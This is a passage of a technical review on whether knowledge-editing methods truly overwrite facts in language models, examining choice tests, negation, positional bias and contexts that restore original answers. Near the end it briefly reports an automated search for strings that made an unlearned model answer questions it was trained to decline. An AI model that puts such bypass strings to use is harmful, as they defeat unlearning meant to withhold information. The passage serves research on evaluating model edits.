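Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured how far the letter a model chooses can differ from what it holds internally. They trained a linear classifier to find the correct option from the model's hidden state just before it answers, and compared the classifier's choices with the model's. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 56.7% of the time, while the classifier found the correct option 76.3% of the time. On science and engineering questions from MMLU, the model and the classifier differed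 in accuracy by only 0.2 points and chose the same option on 91% of questions. So the chosen letter can differ from the answer found in the hidden state, but it seldom did on questions of plain knowledge, which most resemble those in the choice test. Stronger reasons for doubt come from how unedited models behave.

### Unedited models disagree with themselves

Gu and colleagues selected questions to which Llama gave an answer other than the target, and checked that it held to that answer. Yet before any editing, Llama picked the target answer on 33.7% of these questions. By the rule they apply to edits, Llama didn't believe about a third of the answers they had classed as its firm beliefs.

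We can put the edited models on the same scale by estimating how often each one failed to choose an answer it had written. If the published totals cover the same 1,000 questions, they give limits on this rate but not its exact value.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Answer the model wrote | Share of those answers it did not choose |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | original | about 34% |
| AlphaEdit | target | 0% to 26% |
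| RLEdit | target | 42% to 80% |
| UltraEdit | target | 36% to 100% |

The model edited with AlphaEdit kept its new answers more often than the unedited model kept its old ones. The RLEdit model did so less often than the unedited model, by at least eight points, and the UltraEdit model may have been slightly worse or much worse. Ordinary inconsistency could therefore explain much of the gap that Gu and colleagues found, though not all of it for RLEdit.

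This baseline probably understates how consistent the unedited model would be on facts it knows, because the original answers are mostly wrong and the rival in each pair is the answer the dataset gives as correct. A model might well recognise Hind's name without being able to recall it.

*RankAlign* (2025) and other work call this kind of disagreement the generator-validator gap, and *RankAlign* also calls it the task demand gap between production and forced choice. In an early measurement similar to the choice test, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, had models write one correct and one misleading answer to trivia questions, then choose between the two, shown in random order. GPT-4 chose the answer it had written as correct 95.3% of the time, and the open model Alpaca-30B did so 79.9% of the time. This test was probably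 easier than Gu and colleagues', because the model had written the rival answer to be wrong, whereas "Aubert" was once the model's own answer.

Li and colleagues then finetuned Alpaca-30B on its own answers that had passed the consistency check. Its consistency across six tasks rose from 60% to over 90%, without any labelled data. Training can thus make what a model writes more consistent with what it chooses, without supplying new facts. If developers added such a step to an editing method, its score on the choice test might rise for reasons largely unrelated to overwriting.

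### How an update can leave two accepted answers

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tracked the gap during training in *The Future of Facts*. They invented facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a made-up disease, and finetuned eight open models on paraphrases of them. After each pass through the data, they tested whether a model could write the answer and whether it could judge a proposed answer. In every model family, the models learned to judge answers before they learned to write them.

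Davidson and colleagues then replaced the answer in every training sentence and continued training. The models began to write the new answer and almost never wrote the old one. But when the researchers proposed each answer separately, the models could still confirm the old one as well as the new one. They call this a "multi-verse" state, which they attribute to the training sentences never saying that the old answer was wrong. The usual editing objectives also reward the new answer without stating that the old one was false, so edits might leave models in a similar state.

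A model that accepts both names still has to pick one in a two-option test. Picking "Aubert" shows that the old answer is still available, but not that the model rejects "Hind".

The same experiments give Gu and colleagues some support. Ordinary finetuning taught models to recognise a fact before they could write it, whereas a model that writes Hind without choosing him shows the opposite pattern. This suggests that RLEdit and UltraEdit may not just be weaker forms of ordinary training. The comparison is loose, because judging one proposed answer is easier than choosing between two plausible ones.

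Asking the model to judge each answer separately also preserves information that a forced choice discards. On basketball scores from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time. Davidson and colleagues multiplied these rates to estimate how the model would respond if two people each proposed a score and one of them was right. It would accept only the right score in 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4%, both in about 10% and neither in 17.6%. A two-option test would record a preference even in the roughly 27% of cases where the model accepted both scores or neither.

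### Why a likely answer need not be a judged one

Even a perfectly rational agent can be very likely to write an answer and still be unsure that it is correct. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* that the probability of writing an answer depends on both its correctness and how readily the speaker produces it. For example, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are equally correct names for the same event, but people say the first far more often.

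To separate the two, they imagine an agent that writes only what it takes to be correct, and writes only what it takes to be incorrect if someone requests a wrong answer. Let $p_V$ be the probability it gives to an answer's being correct. Let $a$ be the average chance that it writes this answer in the cases where it takes it to be correct, and $b$ the chance that it offers it as a wrong answer in the cases where it takes it to be incorrect. Its probabilities of writing the answer under the two requests are then

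$$p_G = p_V\,a, \qquad p_{G'} = (1-p_V)\,b.$$

Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\frac{p_V}{1-p_V} = \frac{p_G}{p_{G'}}\cdot\frac{b}{a}.$$

If the agent says the answer about as readily in both situations, $b/a$ is close to 1, and its judgement depends only on the ratio of $p_G$ to $p_{G'}$. Suppose that before an edit the model writes "John Russell Hind" with a probability of 1% under either request, and that the edit raises both probabilities to 40%. The name has become forty times as likely, but the odds that the agent gives to its being correct are still even. (The percentages are invented.)

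RLEdit's edits give the target a large likelihood margin, yet the edited model often doesn't choose it. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that a shift in probability doesn't guarantee a stable new memory. Their margin compares the target with the original answer when the model tries to answer correctly, and has no term for $p_{G'}$. An edit that only made Hind's name easier to produce could produce the same pattern, even if no belief in Aubert survived. Researchers could check this by asking the edited model for a wrong answer and counting how often it writes "Hind".

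Rodriguez and colleagues say that language models lack an internally consistent belief about which answers are correct. If they are right, neither the name a model writes nor the letter it chooses shows what it really believes, because no single belief underlies both answers.

### Letters, order and a third option

A model may also choose an answer partly because of its letter. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved all the correct answers on MMLU to a single position. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA normally scored 53.1%, but it scored 68.2% when every correct answer was at A and 41.2% when every one was at D. Most of the effect came from a preference for particular letters, since removing the letters usually reduced it. The preferred letters differed between models trained on the same data, and a few worked examples in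 the prompt could change them.

*Look at the Text* (2024) objects that such results rest on first-token probabilities, and that instruction-tuned models are steadier when judged by their written answers. This offers little reassurance here, because Gu and colleagues require the reply to be a single letter.

Their published prompt always puts the original answer at A and the target at B. According to *GYROval* (2026), fixing the positions adds a constant offset to each model's score. Comparisons between edited and unedited models would still be valid if editing left this offset unchanged, but Gu and colleagues tested both orders only on the unedited model, so their tests don't show whether it did. AlphaEdit's 79.4% might partly reflect a new preference for B. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the same model picked A about 94% of the time when given a passage supporting the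 original answer. The RLEdit and UltraEdit models likewise readily picked B when a passage supported it. A letter preference could still decide the answer when a model has no passage to follow and does not strongly favour either answer.

The unedited model chose the target on 40.7% of questions when it was listed first and 38.4% when it was listed second. These figures rule out a strong overall preference for one letter, but they show little about individual questions. If each figure comes from a single run, the order could affect the model's choice on anywhere from 2.3% to 79.1% of questions. The low end applies if 2.3% of questions get the answer A in both orders and the model picks the same name both times on the rest. The high end applies if the model never picks the target in both orders, so that 40.7% of questions get A both times and 38.4% get B both times.

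Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, prove a general version of this. If every option appears equally often in every position, then

$$\text{spread of letter shares} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}.$$

The left side is the standard deviation of how often the model picks each letter. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen answer changes with the order of the options, and the skew measures how unevenly the model's picks are spread across the letters on those questions. In the example, the left side is 1.15 percentage points, which equals both 2.3% of 50 points and 79.1% of about 1.45 points. Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. Edits that leave an old and a new answer with similar probabilities would create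 more such questions.

The order of the options can also affect whether a model declines to answer. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of items when only the order of the options changed, even though using a single fixed order misstated the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 points. This matters for Gu and colleagues' three-option mode, where they interpret a rise in "uncertain" replies as a sign of damage to the model's internal stability.

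That reading also assumes that a model reports accurately on itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) found that much stronger models misjudge their own behaviour. A short misleading statement in a maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, but both models predicted it would not. Zeng and colleagues also score each model against a simple rule that ignores the question, such as always predicting "no change". The choice test needs a similar baseline, because a model that always replied "B" would pick the target every time under the published prompt.

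Adding the "uncertain" option might have raised the target's share on the unedited model from about 40% to about 50% in two ways. Suppose that, with two options, the model picks the target on 40 of 100 questions and the original answer on 60. With the third option, it might reply "uncertain" on 20 of those 60. If Gu and colleagues left these replies out of the total, the target's share would be 40 of 80, or 50%, even though no question moved to the target. But if their 50% is a share of all 100 questions, at least ten must have moved from the original answer to the target. The three-option prompt also adds an instruction about when to choose "uncertain", so the extra wording might have contributed. Either way, some of the model's 60 choices of the original answer were not firm.

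### Which questions a rate covers

The same uncertainty affects the conflict between Gu and colleagues' text, where RLEdit and UltraEdit score below the unedited model, and their table, where both score above it. The unedited model scores 33.7% in the table, but it scored 38.4% in their check with the answers in the published order, averaged over three wordings. This 4.7-point difference is larger than UltraEdit's gain in the table. Against 38.4%, UltraEdit's 37.3% is a slight loss, which matches the text, but RLEdit's 41.9% is still a gain. If the text refers to the three-option mode, where the unedited model scored at least 50%, both editors could easily score below it.

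The conflict over which questions the experiments used is more serious. They were surface failure cases according to the appendix but surface compliance cases according to a figure caption. An invented set of 100 edits shows how much the choice of questions matters. The model writes the target on 70 edits and chooses it on 42, and 35 edits pass both tests.

| Questions counted | Number | Target chosen | Rate |
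|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 100 | 42 | 42% |
| Model wrote the target | 70 | 35 | 50% |
| Model did not write the target | 30 | 7 | 23% |
| Wrote it but did not choose it (surface compliance) | 35 | 0 | 0% |
| Chose it but did not write it (surface failure) | 7 | 7 | 100% |

The model is the same in every row. Gu and colleagues' charts give some evidence of which row their published rates belong in. The charts plot the target's share separately for "surface compliance" and "surface failure", in both the two-option and the three-option mode. Under the strict definitions, the bars for whichever mode defined the groups would have to be at 0% and 100%. Gu and colleagues may instead have sorted the questions by whether the model wrote the target, which corresponds to the second and third rows here. If so, the appendix's rule would put RLEdit's 41.9% in the third row, among edits that had already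 failed in free generation.

Selecting questions can also make a model look more sensitive to passages than it is. Suppose that adding any passage, even an irrelevant one, reverses a fifth of the model's choices. Among the 35 surface compliance cases, the target's share would rise from 0% to 20%, because every reversal would be a switch to the target. Over all 100 edits, it would rise only from 42% to about 45%, because the model would also switch away from some targets. Gu and colleagues claim that edited models respond more sharply to supporting passages, but they cite a figure limited to surface compliance cases, so some of the rise may come from the selection.

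### The missing control

Gu and colleagues have a good reply to much of this. Whatever the choice of letter shows about belief, an edit is unreliable if the model picks the old answer whenever it appears in the prompt. Real prompts often contain the old answer, for example in a document written before the correction or in a message from a user who is sure it was Aubert. Even if the failure comes partly from letter preferences or ordinary inconsistency, the user still gets the wrong name. Some evidence also supports this reply by showing that models can pass this kind of test after an edit. AlphaEdit did well with the same prompt, and Slocum and colleagues' SDF models did about as well on two-option questions as on open ones.

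But the reply defends a claim about reliability. To show that the old belief survived, Gu and colleagues would need to run the same test on facts that the model has undisputedly learned. They could take facts from pretraining that the unedited Llama writes correctly and pair each with a wrong answer. A random astronomer would be too weak a rival, since "Aubert" was once the model's first choice. A fairer rival is the wrong answer to which the model gives the highest likelihood, on questions where the model's likelihood margin is similar to the margins of the edits, around 8 for RLEdit.

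Researchers should present each pair in both orders and report the flip rate alongside the average. Asking about each name separately would show whether the model accepts both or neither. Researchers should also test the edited models on the pretrained facts, because editing may have harmed their ability to choose between options at all. Nearly unchanged MMLU scores make that unlikely for UltraEdit.

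RLEdit's edited model failed to choose at least 42% of the answers it wrote. If Llama confirmed 95% of its pretrained answers, as GPT-4 did on trivia, this failure rate would make the edits look very different from ordinary knowledge. If Llama confirmed only 60%, it would already fail to confirm 40% of its pretrained answers, so a rate of 42% would be close to normal and the choice test would give little reason to think that the old beliefs had survived.

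## Whether edits teach a fact or tie a word to a name

Suppose an edit makes a model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French". (Darrieux was a French actress, and the false target comes from CounterFact.) The model may have learned something about her, or it may only have learned to produce "English" soon after reading her name. Efficacy and generalization can't distinguish these possibilities, because the edited prompt and its paraphrases all contain her name and all have "English" as the target. Specificity can't either, because it is measured on prompts about other subjects.

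A better test would keep the name in the prompt but change the right answer. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports two such tests. One added "not" to the prompt, which made "English" wrong. The other asked whether the new statement was true, so the right answer was "True" instead of the word the edit had installed.

### Teaching "is" and asking "is not"

Liu and colleagues tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT, AlphaEdit and several newer ones. They used each method to make 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The edits came from CounterFact, ZsRE, MQuAKE and Wiki-Counterfact. One Wiki-Counterfact edit changes Carl Sagan's employer to the BBC.

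They also taught with a negated prompt, installing "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" instead of after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is". A model that took in the meaning of the negated sentence would learn that English is not her mother language. Two ways of teaching and two ways of asking give four rates, each the share of prompts on which the output exactly matches the target.

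| AlphaEdit on Llama (Liu and colleagues) | Taught "is", asked "is" | Taught "is", asked "is not" | Taught "is not", asked "is not" | Taught "is not", asked "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 96.0% | 83.0% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 93.6% | 86.8% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 89.8% | 73.2% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 64.2% | 36.2% |

After a CounterFact edit that changes Darrieux's language to English, a model may also complete "Darrieux's language is not" with "English". Edited models repeat the new answer after "is not" in almost three quarters of cases, with rates from 66.9% to 76.7% across all nine editors. When the edit is made on the negated sentence instead, the model gives as true what that sentence denied 83.0% of the time.

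Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets conflicts with their own results for Wiki-Counterfact, where the Llama models write the target after "is not" only 4.2% to 8.2% of the time. They also write that error rates are usually higher on that dataset than on the others, but on Llama they are much lower.

This result shouldn't count as a pass, though. Liu and colleagues also scored the edits by comparing probabilities, and the AlphaEdit model still gave the target a higher probability than the original answer after "is not" on 78.2% of the Wiki-Counterfact prompts. It seems that the model usually generated neither answer, and that "not" seldom changed which of the two was more probable.

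### Judging the new statement

For the second test, Liu and colleagues joined the prompt and the target into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". They told the model to act as a strict fact-checker and reply with one word, "True" or "False".

| Models edited with AlphaEdit (Liu and colleagues) | Llama, writes the target | Llama, judges it true | Qwen, writes the target | Qwen, judges it true |
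|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 76.5% | 86.0% | 31.2% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 70.9% | 82.4% | 47.3% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 33.5% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 65.8% | 42.0% | 16.8% |

The drops on Qwen are large and resemble the gap Gu and colleagues found between writing an answer and choosing it. AlphaEdit does comparatively well again on Llama, with the highest share of "True" answers among the nine editors on three of the four datasets.

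The scoring rule makes these rates somewhat too low. Liu and colleagues dropped every statement that the model judged true both before and after the edit, but kept those it judged true before and false after. Suppose the unedited model judges 30 of 100 statements true. After the edits, it judges 24 of those 30 true, along with 49 of the other 70. The edited model therefore judges 73% of the statements true, but dropping the 24 that it judged true both times gives a rate of 49 out of 76, or 64%.

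A more serious gap is that nobody asked about the opposite statement, so a model that answered "True" to every question would score perfectly. Something like this may have happened with EMMET, an editor related to MEMIT. On MQuAKE, the Qwen model it edited wrote the target for 38.2% of prompts but judged 74.1% of the statements true, while no other editor got above 16.8%. Asking whether Darrieux's mother tongue is French would have exposed a general tendency to answer "True", as well as the state Davidson and colleagues described, in which a model accepts both the old answer and the new one.

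### Why steering one token might reward a shortcut

Liu and colleagues explain their results by analogy with adversarial examples. Researchers can make an image classifier label a picture of a panda "gibbon" by adding a faint pattern of noise that has nothing to do with gibbons. They search for the smallest change that produces that label, and a network can produce a label in many ways that don't depend on what the picture shows.

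A locate-then-edit method also searches for a small change that produces a chosen output. It looks for the value $m$ that the subject's key $k$ should retrieve. The objective rewards the output "English" but doesn't penalize it where it is wrong. The words between the name and the answer, "is" or "is not", matter only to the extent that they happen to influence the search.

A transformer of this kind processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at "Darrieux" can't depend on the words that come after it. The key $k$ is therefore the same in "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and in its negation, and the edited weights return the same value for both. Any difference in how the model treats the two prompts must come from later layers.

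But the same is true of facts the model learned in pretraining. If Meng and colleagues are right that an unedited model retrieves what it knows about a subject at the last token of the name, then "not" has to act after retrieval for those facts too. So the architecture alone doesn't make an edited fact less sensitive to negation than an ordinary one.

The title of Liu and colleagues' paper could also make a narrower claim than "shortcut". If the edit had only tied the word "English" to the name, the model should also write it after "Danielle Darrieux was born in" or "Danielle Darrieux worked as". The negated prompts are still about a mother language, and "English" is a language, so they can't distinguish a link between the name and the word alone from a link between a question and its answer that ignores "not". Questions about other properties of the same person would separate the two, but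 Liu and colleagues didn't include any.

They regard the conflict between precise editing and full meaning as inherent in these methods. That seems too strong. The search for $m$ could include the negated prompt and penalize "English" there, much as ROME already adds a term for the phrase "14 Irene is a". *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a cruder experiment, which used AlphaEdit to install 1,000 facts in negated form. This only slightly improved the models' ability to detect false claims in negated text.

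The reversed edits are harder to dismiss than the "is not" queries because they can be compared with the unedited model, which seldom says that Darrieux's language is English. After an edit on a sentence denying that it is English, the model says it is most of the time. But this problem isn't specific to locate-then-edit methods, since SDF also implanted facts from documents that Slocum and colleagues had marked as false. Training on a sentence tends to make its words more likely, and language models seem to be poor at taking a denial into account, whichever method changes the weights.

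### What unedited models do with "not"

Liu and colleagues don't report how often the unedited models write "French" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Without that number, 73.1% could mean that the edit only tied a word to a name, or it could just reflect how these models treat negation.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to the missing baseline. The study took questions that a model answered correctly, inserted a negation ("What is not the capital of Spain?") and counted how often the model gave the same answer again. The eight models did so in 37% to 71% of cases, averaged over the benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna about 52%.

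The worst of the eight was Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the model that Liu and colleagues edited. It repeated its answer on 56.7% of questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and on 86.5% of those from RippleEdits. With AlphaEdit, the edited Llama repeated the target on 53.4% to 87.5% of negated prompts, excluding Wiki-Counterfact, which is nearly the same range. The questions and prompt formats differ, so this doesn't prove that edited facts fare no worse than unedited ones, but it removes most of the reason to think they do.

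Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeat their original answer more often when they are more confident in it, and looked inside several models to see why. When a question is negated, certain attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) give less attention to the words that carry the answer, such as "Spain". Other parts of the network promote a default alternative of the right type, such as "Paris". In Gemma 3-12B, one of these attention heads gave those words 36.3% of its attention in the plain question and 8.6% when the model handled the negation correctly. When the model failed, the share fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. The mechanism also operated in the failures, but too weakly to overcome the support for "Madrid".

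When an editor makes its target answer very probable, as AlphaEdit did in Gu and colleagues' experiments, this mechanism has trouble suppressing that answer. We should therefore expect the model to still give the answer quite often when the prompt contains "not", even if it had learned the edited fact as well as any other.

A second baseline is less favourable to the editing methods. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 648 pairs of plain and negated prompts, comparing the probabilities of two candidate answers. One negated prompt was "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right answer higher on 95.2% of the plain prompts but only 50.5% of the negated ones. In a similar comparison, Liu and colleagues' AlphaEdit model ranked the edit's target above the original answer after "is not" on 94.6% of CounterFact prompts,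 an error rate nearly twice Llama's 49.5% on negated prompts.

However, the two tasks aren't equally hard. An animal that isn't an amphibian might well be a mammal, whereas "French" is only one of thousands of languages that could truthfully follow "is not" for a person who speaks English. Zhou and colleagues also found that the negation shifted the balance between the two answers in the right direction on 97.4% of pairs, so a wrong answer after "not" doesn't mean the word had no effect. When they stopped the attention layers above a certain depth from drawing on earlier words, Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%, so those layers had been overriding a signal the model already had.

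Training can also improve how a model handles negation while leaving its facts alone. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B to move further from its original answer when a prompt contained a negation, and to move furthest where it had been most confident. On PopQA, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1% to 96.6%, while accuracy on the plain questions hardly changed. Running Liu and colleagues' test on a model trained this way could show whether the edit is at fault. It would be if the model rejected "Madrid" after "not" but still wrote "English" for Darrieux.

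### Contexts that bring back the original answer

Negation tests check whether a model gives the new answer where it shouldn't. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for the opposite failure, in which the old answer returns. They call an edit superficial when the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but goes back to the old one when certain text comes before the prompt. (This is a different Xie from the one who led *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*.)

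They used three kinds of text, all of them built around the original answer. The first is a summary of that answer's Wikipedia page, up to three sentences long. The second is the answer repeated several times. The third is a question containing the old fact, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before a prompt about the president, where the edit had installed Donald Trump. Their main metric, OM, is the share of these prompts on which the edited model outputs the original answer $o$:

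$$\text{OM} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_{\theta'}(a \oplus x) = o\}\big],$$

where $a$ is the added text, $x$ the prompt and $\oplus$ joins them. A second metric, OP, counts the prompts on which the original answer is merely more probable than the target.

| OM on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CounterFact (Xie and colleagues) | Wikipedia summary | Answer repeated | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 35.16% | 34.47% | 33.73% |
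| ROME | 54.95% | 61.74% | 38.37% |
| MEMIT | 52.75% | 40.15% | 37.21% |
| PMET | 70.33% | 66.67% | 39.29% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.53% | 68.18% | 34.52% |

PMET and AlphaEdit score at least 94.9% on efficacy here, but models edited with them return to the original answer in over 70% of cases with the Wikipedia summary. Xie and colleagues present this as superficial editing in over 70% of cases, but their appendix shows that the cases were not drawn at random.

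To build the test set, they used ROME to edit facts that the model knew, put each kind of text before the prompt, and kept only the prompts on which the model returned to its original answer. They did the same with MEMIT and MEND and pooled the results. Every prompt in the set had therefore made at least one edited model revert. The rates also come from few prompts. Every rate in the Wikipedia column is a whole multiple of 1/91, which suggests that there were 91 prompts and that AlphaEdit failed on 66 of them.

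So AlphaEdit's 72.53% shows that most of the prompts that broke an edit by one of three older methods also break one by AlphaEdit, even though AlphaEdit wasn't used to select them. Because the prompts were selected this way, the figure doesn't estimate how often AlphaEdit's edits fail in general. It is still a bad result for an editor that is supposed to improve on older methods. The corresponding figure for AlphaEdit was lower on ZsRE (43.66%) and on CounterFact with Qwen2.5-7B (53.57%).

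Results are very different on a test that doesn't select for failure. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) introduced CHED, which places sentences before CounterFact prompts. These sentences are based on the subject, the old answer, the new answer or something related to one of them. Editors that did well without such sentences often failed with them. In *SUIT* (2025), which introduced an editor of the same name, MEMIT scored 73.6%, AlphaEdit 88.6% and SUIT 92.0% when the old answer was in the preceding text.

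Of the newer editors tested on anything like these measures, SUIT comes closest to passing, though that result is on CHED, not on Xie and colleagues' harder prompts. Much of what CHED detects has little to do with the old answer in particular. When the added sentence was based on the subject instead of the old answer, AlphaEdit scored 92.7%, only about four points higher, and the difference for MEMIT was under two points. None of the nine editors in Liu and colleagues' study, including those from 2025, passes the negation test. MEMIT-LTI, which came out of research on overfitting in edited models, had the lowest error after "is not" on CounterFact, at 66.9%. Liu and colleagues left out hypernetwork editors such as RLEdit, and neither they nor Xie and colleagues tested UltraEdit, so these experiments don't cover the two methods that did worst on the choice test.

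An edit can also still work when the prompt is reworded but leave the model more uncertain. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) varies a prompt's meaning slightly and measures how uncertain the model becomes. Weight-changing editors consistently raised this uncertainty, even after a single edit.

### Evidence or attack

Although Xie and colleagues call their added texts attacks, a model may be right to trust a credible passage that states the old fact, since the passage could be newer or better informed than the edit. Gu and colleagues' passages supporting the original answer were of this kind, and they swayed the unedited model too.

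How well this defence works depends on the text. A Wikipedia summary about Joe Biden probably mentions that he was president, which is some evidence, but a summary about the French language doesn't mention Danielle Darrieux. Repeating "French" provides no evidence, yet it brought back the original answer on 68.18% of the prompts in that condition for AlphaEdit. A question, which contains no claim either, brought it back on about a third. These reversals look more like the effect of having just read a word than a reasoned change of mind.

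Some prompts make it very hard for the model to disagree. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), which presents another editing method, uses two prompts meant to induce doubt. One gives the new answer and then objects that it "contradicts my understanding". The stronger one states the old fact, adds a reply that accepts it and apologizes for the confusion, and asks for the answer again. A model that then returns to the old answer is mostly continuing the prompt, so its reply is weak evidence about what the edit did to its weights.

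### Which parts of the network bring the old answer back

Xie and colleagues then tried to find where in the network the original answer comes from. They ran each model edited with ROME or MEMIT twice, once on the plain prompt and once with the added text. They copied a single hidden state from the second run into the first, one layer at a time, and recorded the final probabilities of the original and target answers.

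The copied states at the last token of the subject's name mattered in the earlier layers, where they made the target less probable. Those at the last token of the prompt mattered in the later layers, where the original answer became more probable than the target, so something between those two places was adding the original answer.

The original answer apparently wasn't coming from the place where the edit had been made. Xie and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state in the middle of the network directly into probabilities for the next token, skipping the remaining layers. At the subject's name, the added text suppressed the edit's target answer in roughly layers 5 to 15, but the original answer still ranked below it.

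At the end of the prompt, the feed-forward blocks consistently lowered the original answer's probability, while a few late attention layers raised it sharply. To test whether these attention layers caused the reversal, the researchers set the output of selected ones to zero in the run with the added text, then copied the hidden states across as before. With this change, the original answer no longer overtook the target.

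They narrowed this down to individual attention heads. They switched off the heads whose output, read through the logit lens, gave the original answer a probability above 10%.

| Average probability with the added text (Xie and colleagues) | Original answer, heads on | Original answer, heads off | Target, heads on | Target, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ROME | 57.2% | 35.6% | 16.5% | 20.7% |
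| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 56.9% | 37.4% | 15.7% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 57.8% | 36.5% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 57.5% | 32.4% | 12.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ROME | 55.7% | 40.0% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MEMIT | 55.0% | 37.3% | 13.8% | 22.2% |

The heads contribute, since the original answer loses 16 to 25 points without them. But it remains ahead of the target on average in all six rows, so other parts of the network must also support it.

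The last step goes inside each head. A head writes its result into the hidden state through an output matrix, and singular value decomposition splits that matrix into separate directions $u_i$. The head's output is then a weighted sum,

$$z = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i,$$

in which the input determines the weights $\lambda_i$. Xie and colleagues removed one direction at a time, noted how far the original answer's probability in the head's output fell, and kept the 5% of directions with the largest effect. In one Llama head, these directions together put the original answer among the five most likely tokens in 64.4% of cases, and the target in only 4.5%. The comparison is lopsided, because they had picked the directions for their effect on the original answer. Removing the directions from the running model is a fairer test, and its effect was modest. The original answer's probability fell by 5 to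 9 points and the target's rose by 3 to 5.

The experiments by Xie and colleagues show that these heads help to put the original answer into the output, which is weaker than their conclusion that the heads and directions encode the original knowledge. Attention carries information forward from earlier words, and in two of the three conditions those words include the answer. A Wikipedia summary nearly always names its subject too. A head that only copied "French" from the added text would pass all of these tests, even in a model whose weights no longer connected French with Darrieux.

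Repeating "Spanish" before the prompt instead could distinguish copying from recall. If the same heads then promoted "Spanish" just as strongly, they would be copying. Another test would be to use text that suggests the old answer without naming it, such as a description of Darrieux's childhood in France.

The closest experiment to the second test concerns unlearning, which aims to make a model forget something without replacing it. Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to decline questions about certain subjects, then used an automated search to find strings of characters that made it answer when added to a question. Late attention heads were active here too, and removing the top 10% of their directions lowered the old answer's probability from 54.0% to 29.0%. The added string was not a text about the answer, so this looks more like recall from the weights, but the search targeted that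 answer and the string may have helped to supply it. The experiment covered 50 prompts, and a model that has learned to refuse may not behave like one that has learned a new answer.

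## Whether reading a model's activations can settle the matter

Switching off attention heads can show which parts of a network help to produce an old answer, but not whether the model takes that answer to be true. The network might copy "Aubert" from its prompt the way a historian quotes a claim she rejects. To learn about belief from activations, researchers need to find an internal state that represents truth, and they need a standard for recognising it.

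### Four conditions for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed such a standard. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief fail for language models. An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering her a dollar if the one she picks happens. A language model can't receive the dollar and may have no use for it. But researchers can read and alter every number in the network, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation. They ask for one in language models because the behavioural evidence is thin and researchers can examine the internals so closely.

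Their standard applies to an internal state together with a way of decoding it, such as a truth probe. A state can meet each of the four conditions to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the decoded verdicts are mostly right on questions the model ought to be able to answer. We ascribe beliefs to a system partly to explain its success, and states that were usually wrong couldn't explain it. An implanted falsehood doesn't violate this condition, because researchers check accuracy on well-known facts before they apply the probe to the edited fact.

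Coherence means that the probe's classifications are consistent with each other. If the probe classifies "Hind discovered 14 Irene" as true, it should classify the negation as false, and rewording the sentence shouldn't change the result. Without this consistency, we couldn't say what the model's view was.

Uniformity means that the same decoding works across subjects, such as asteroids and cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, because a probe is useful only if it works where nobody knows in advance what the model believes. An edited fact is such a case. Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions for positive and negative statements about the same cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein cite as weak evidence against uniformity in current models.

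Use means that the model draws on the state, in the way one draws on a belief, when it produces its output.

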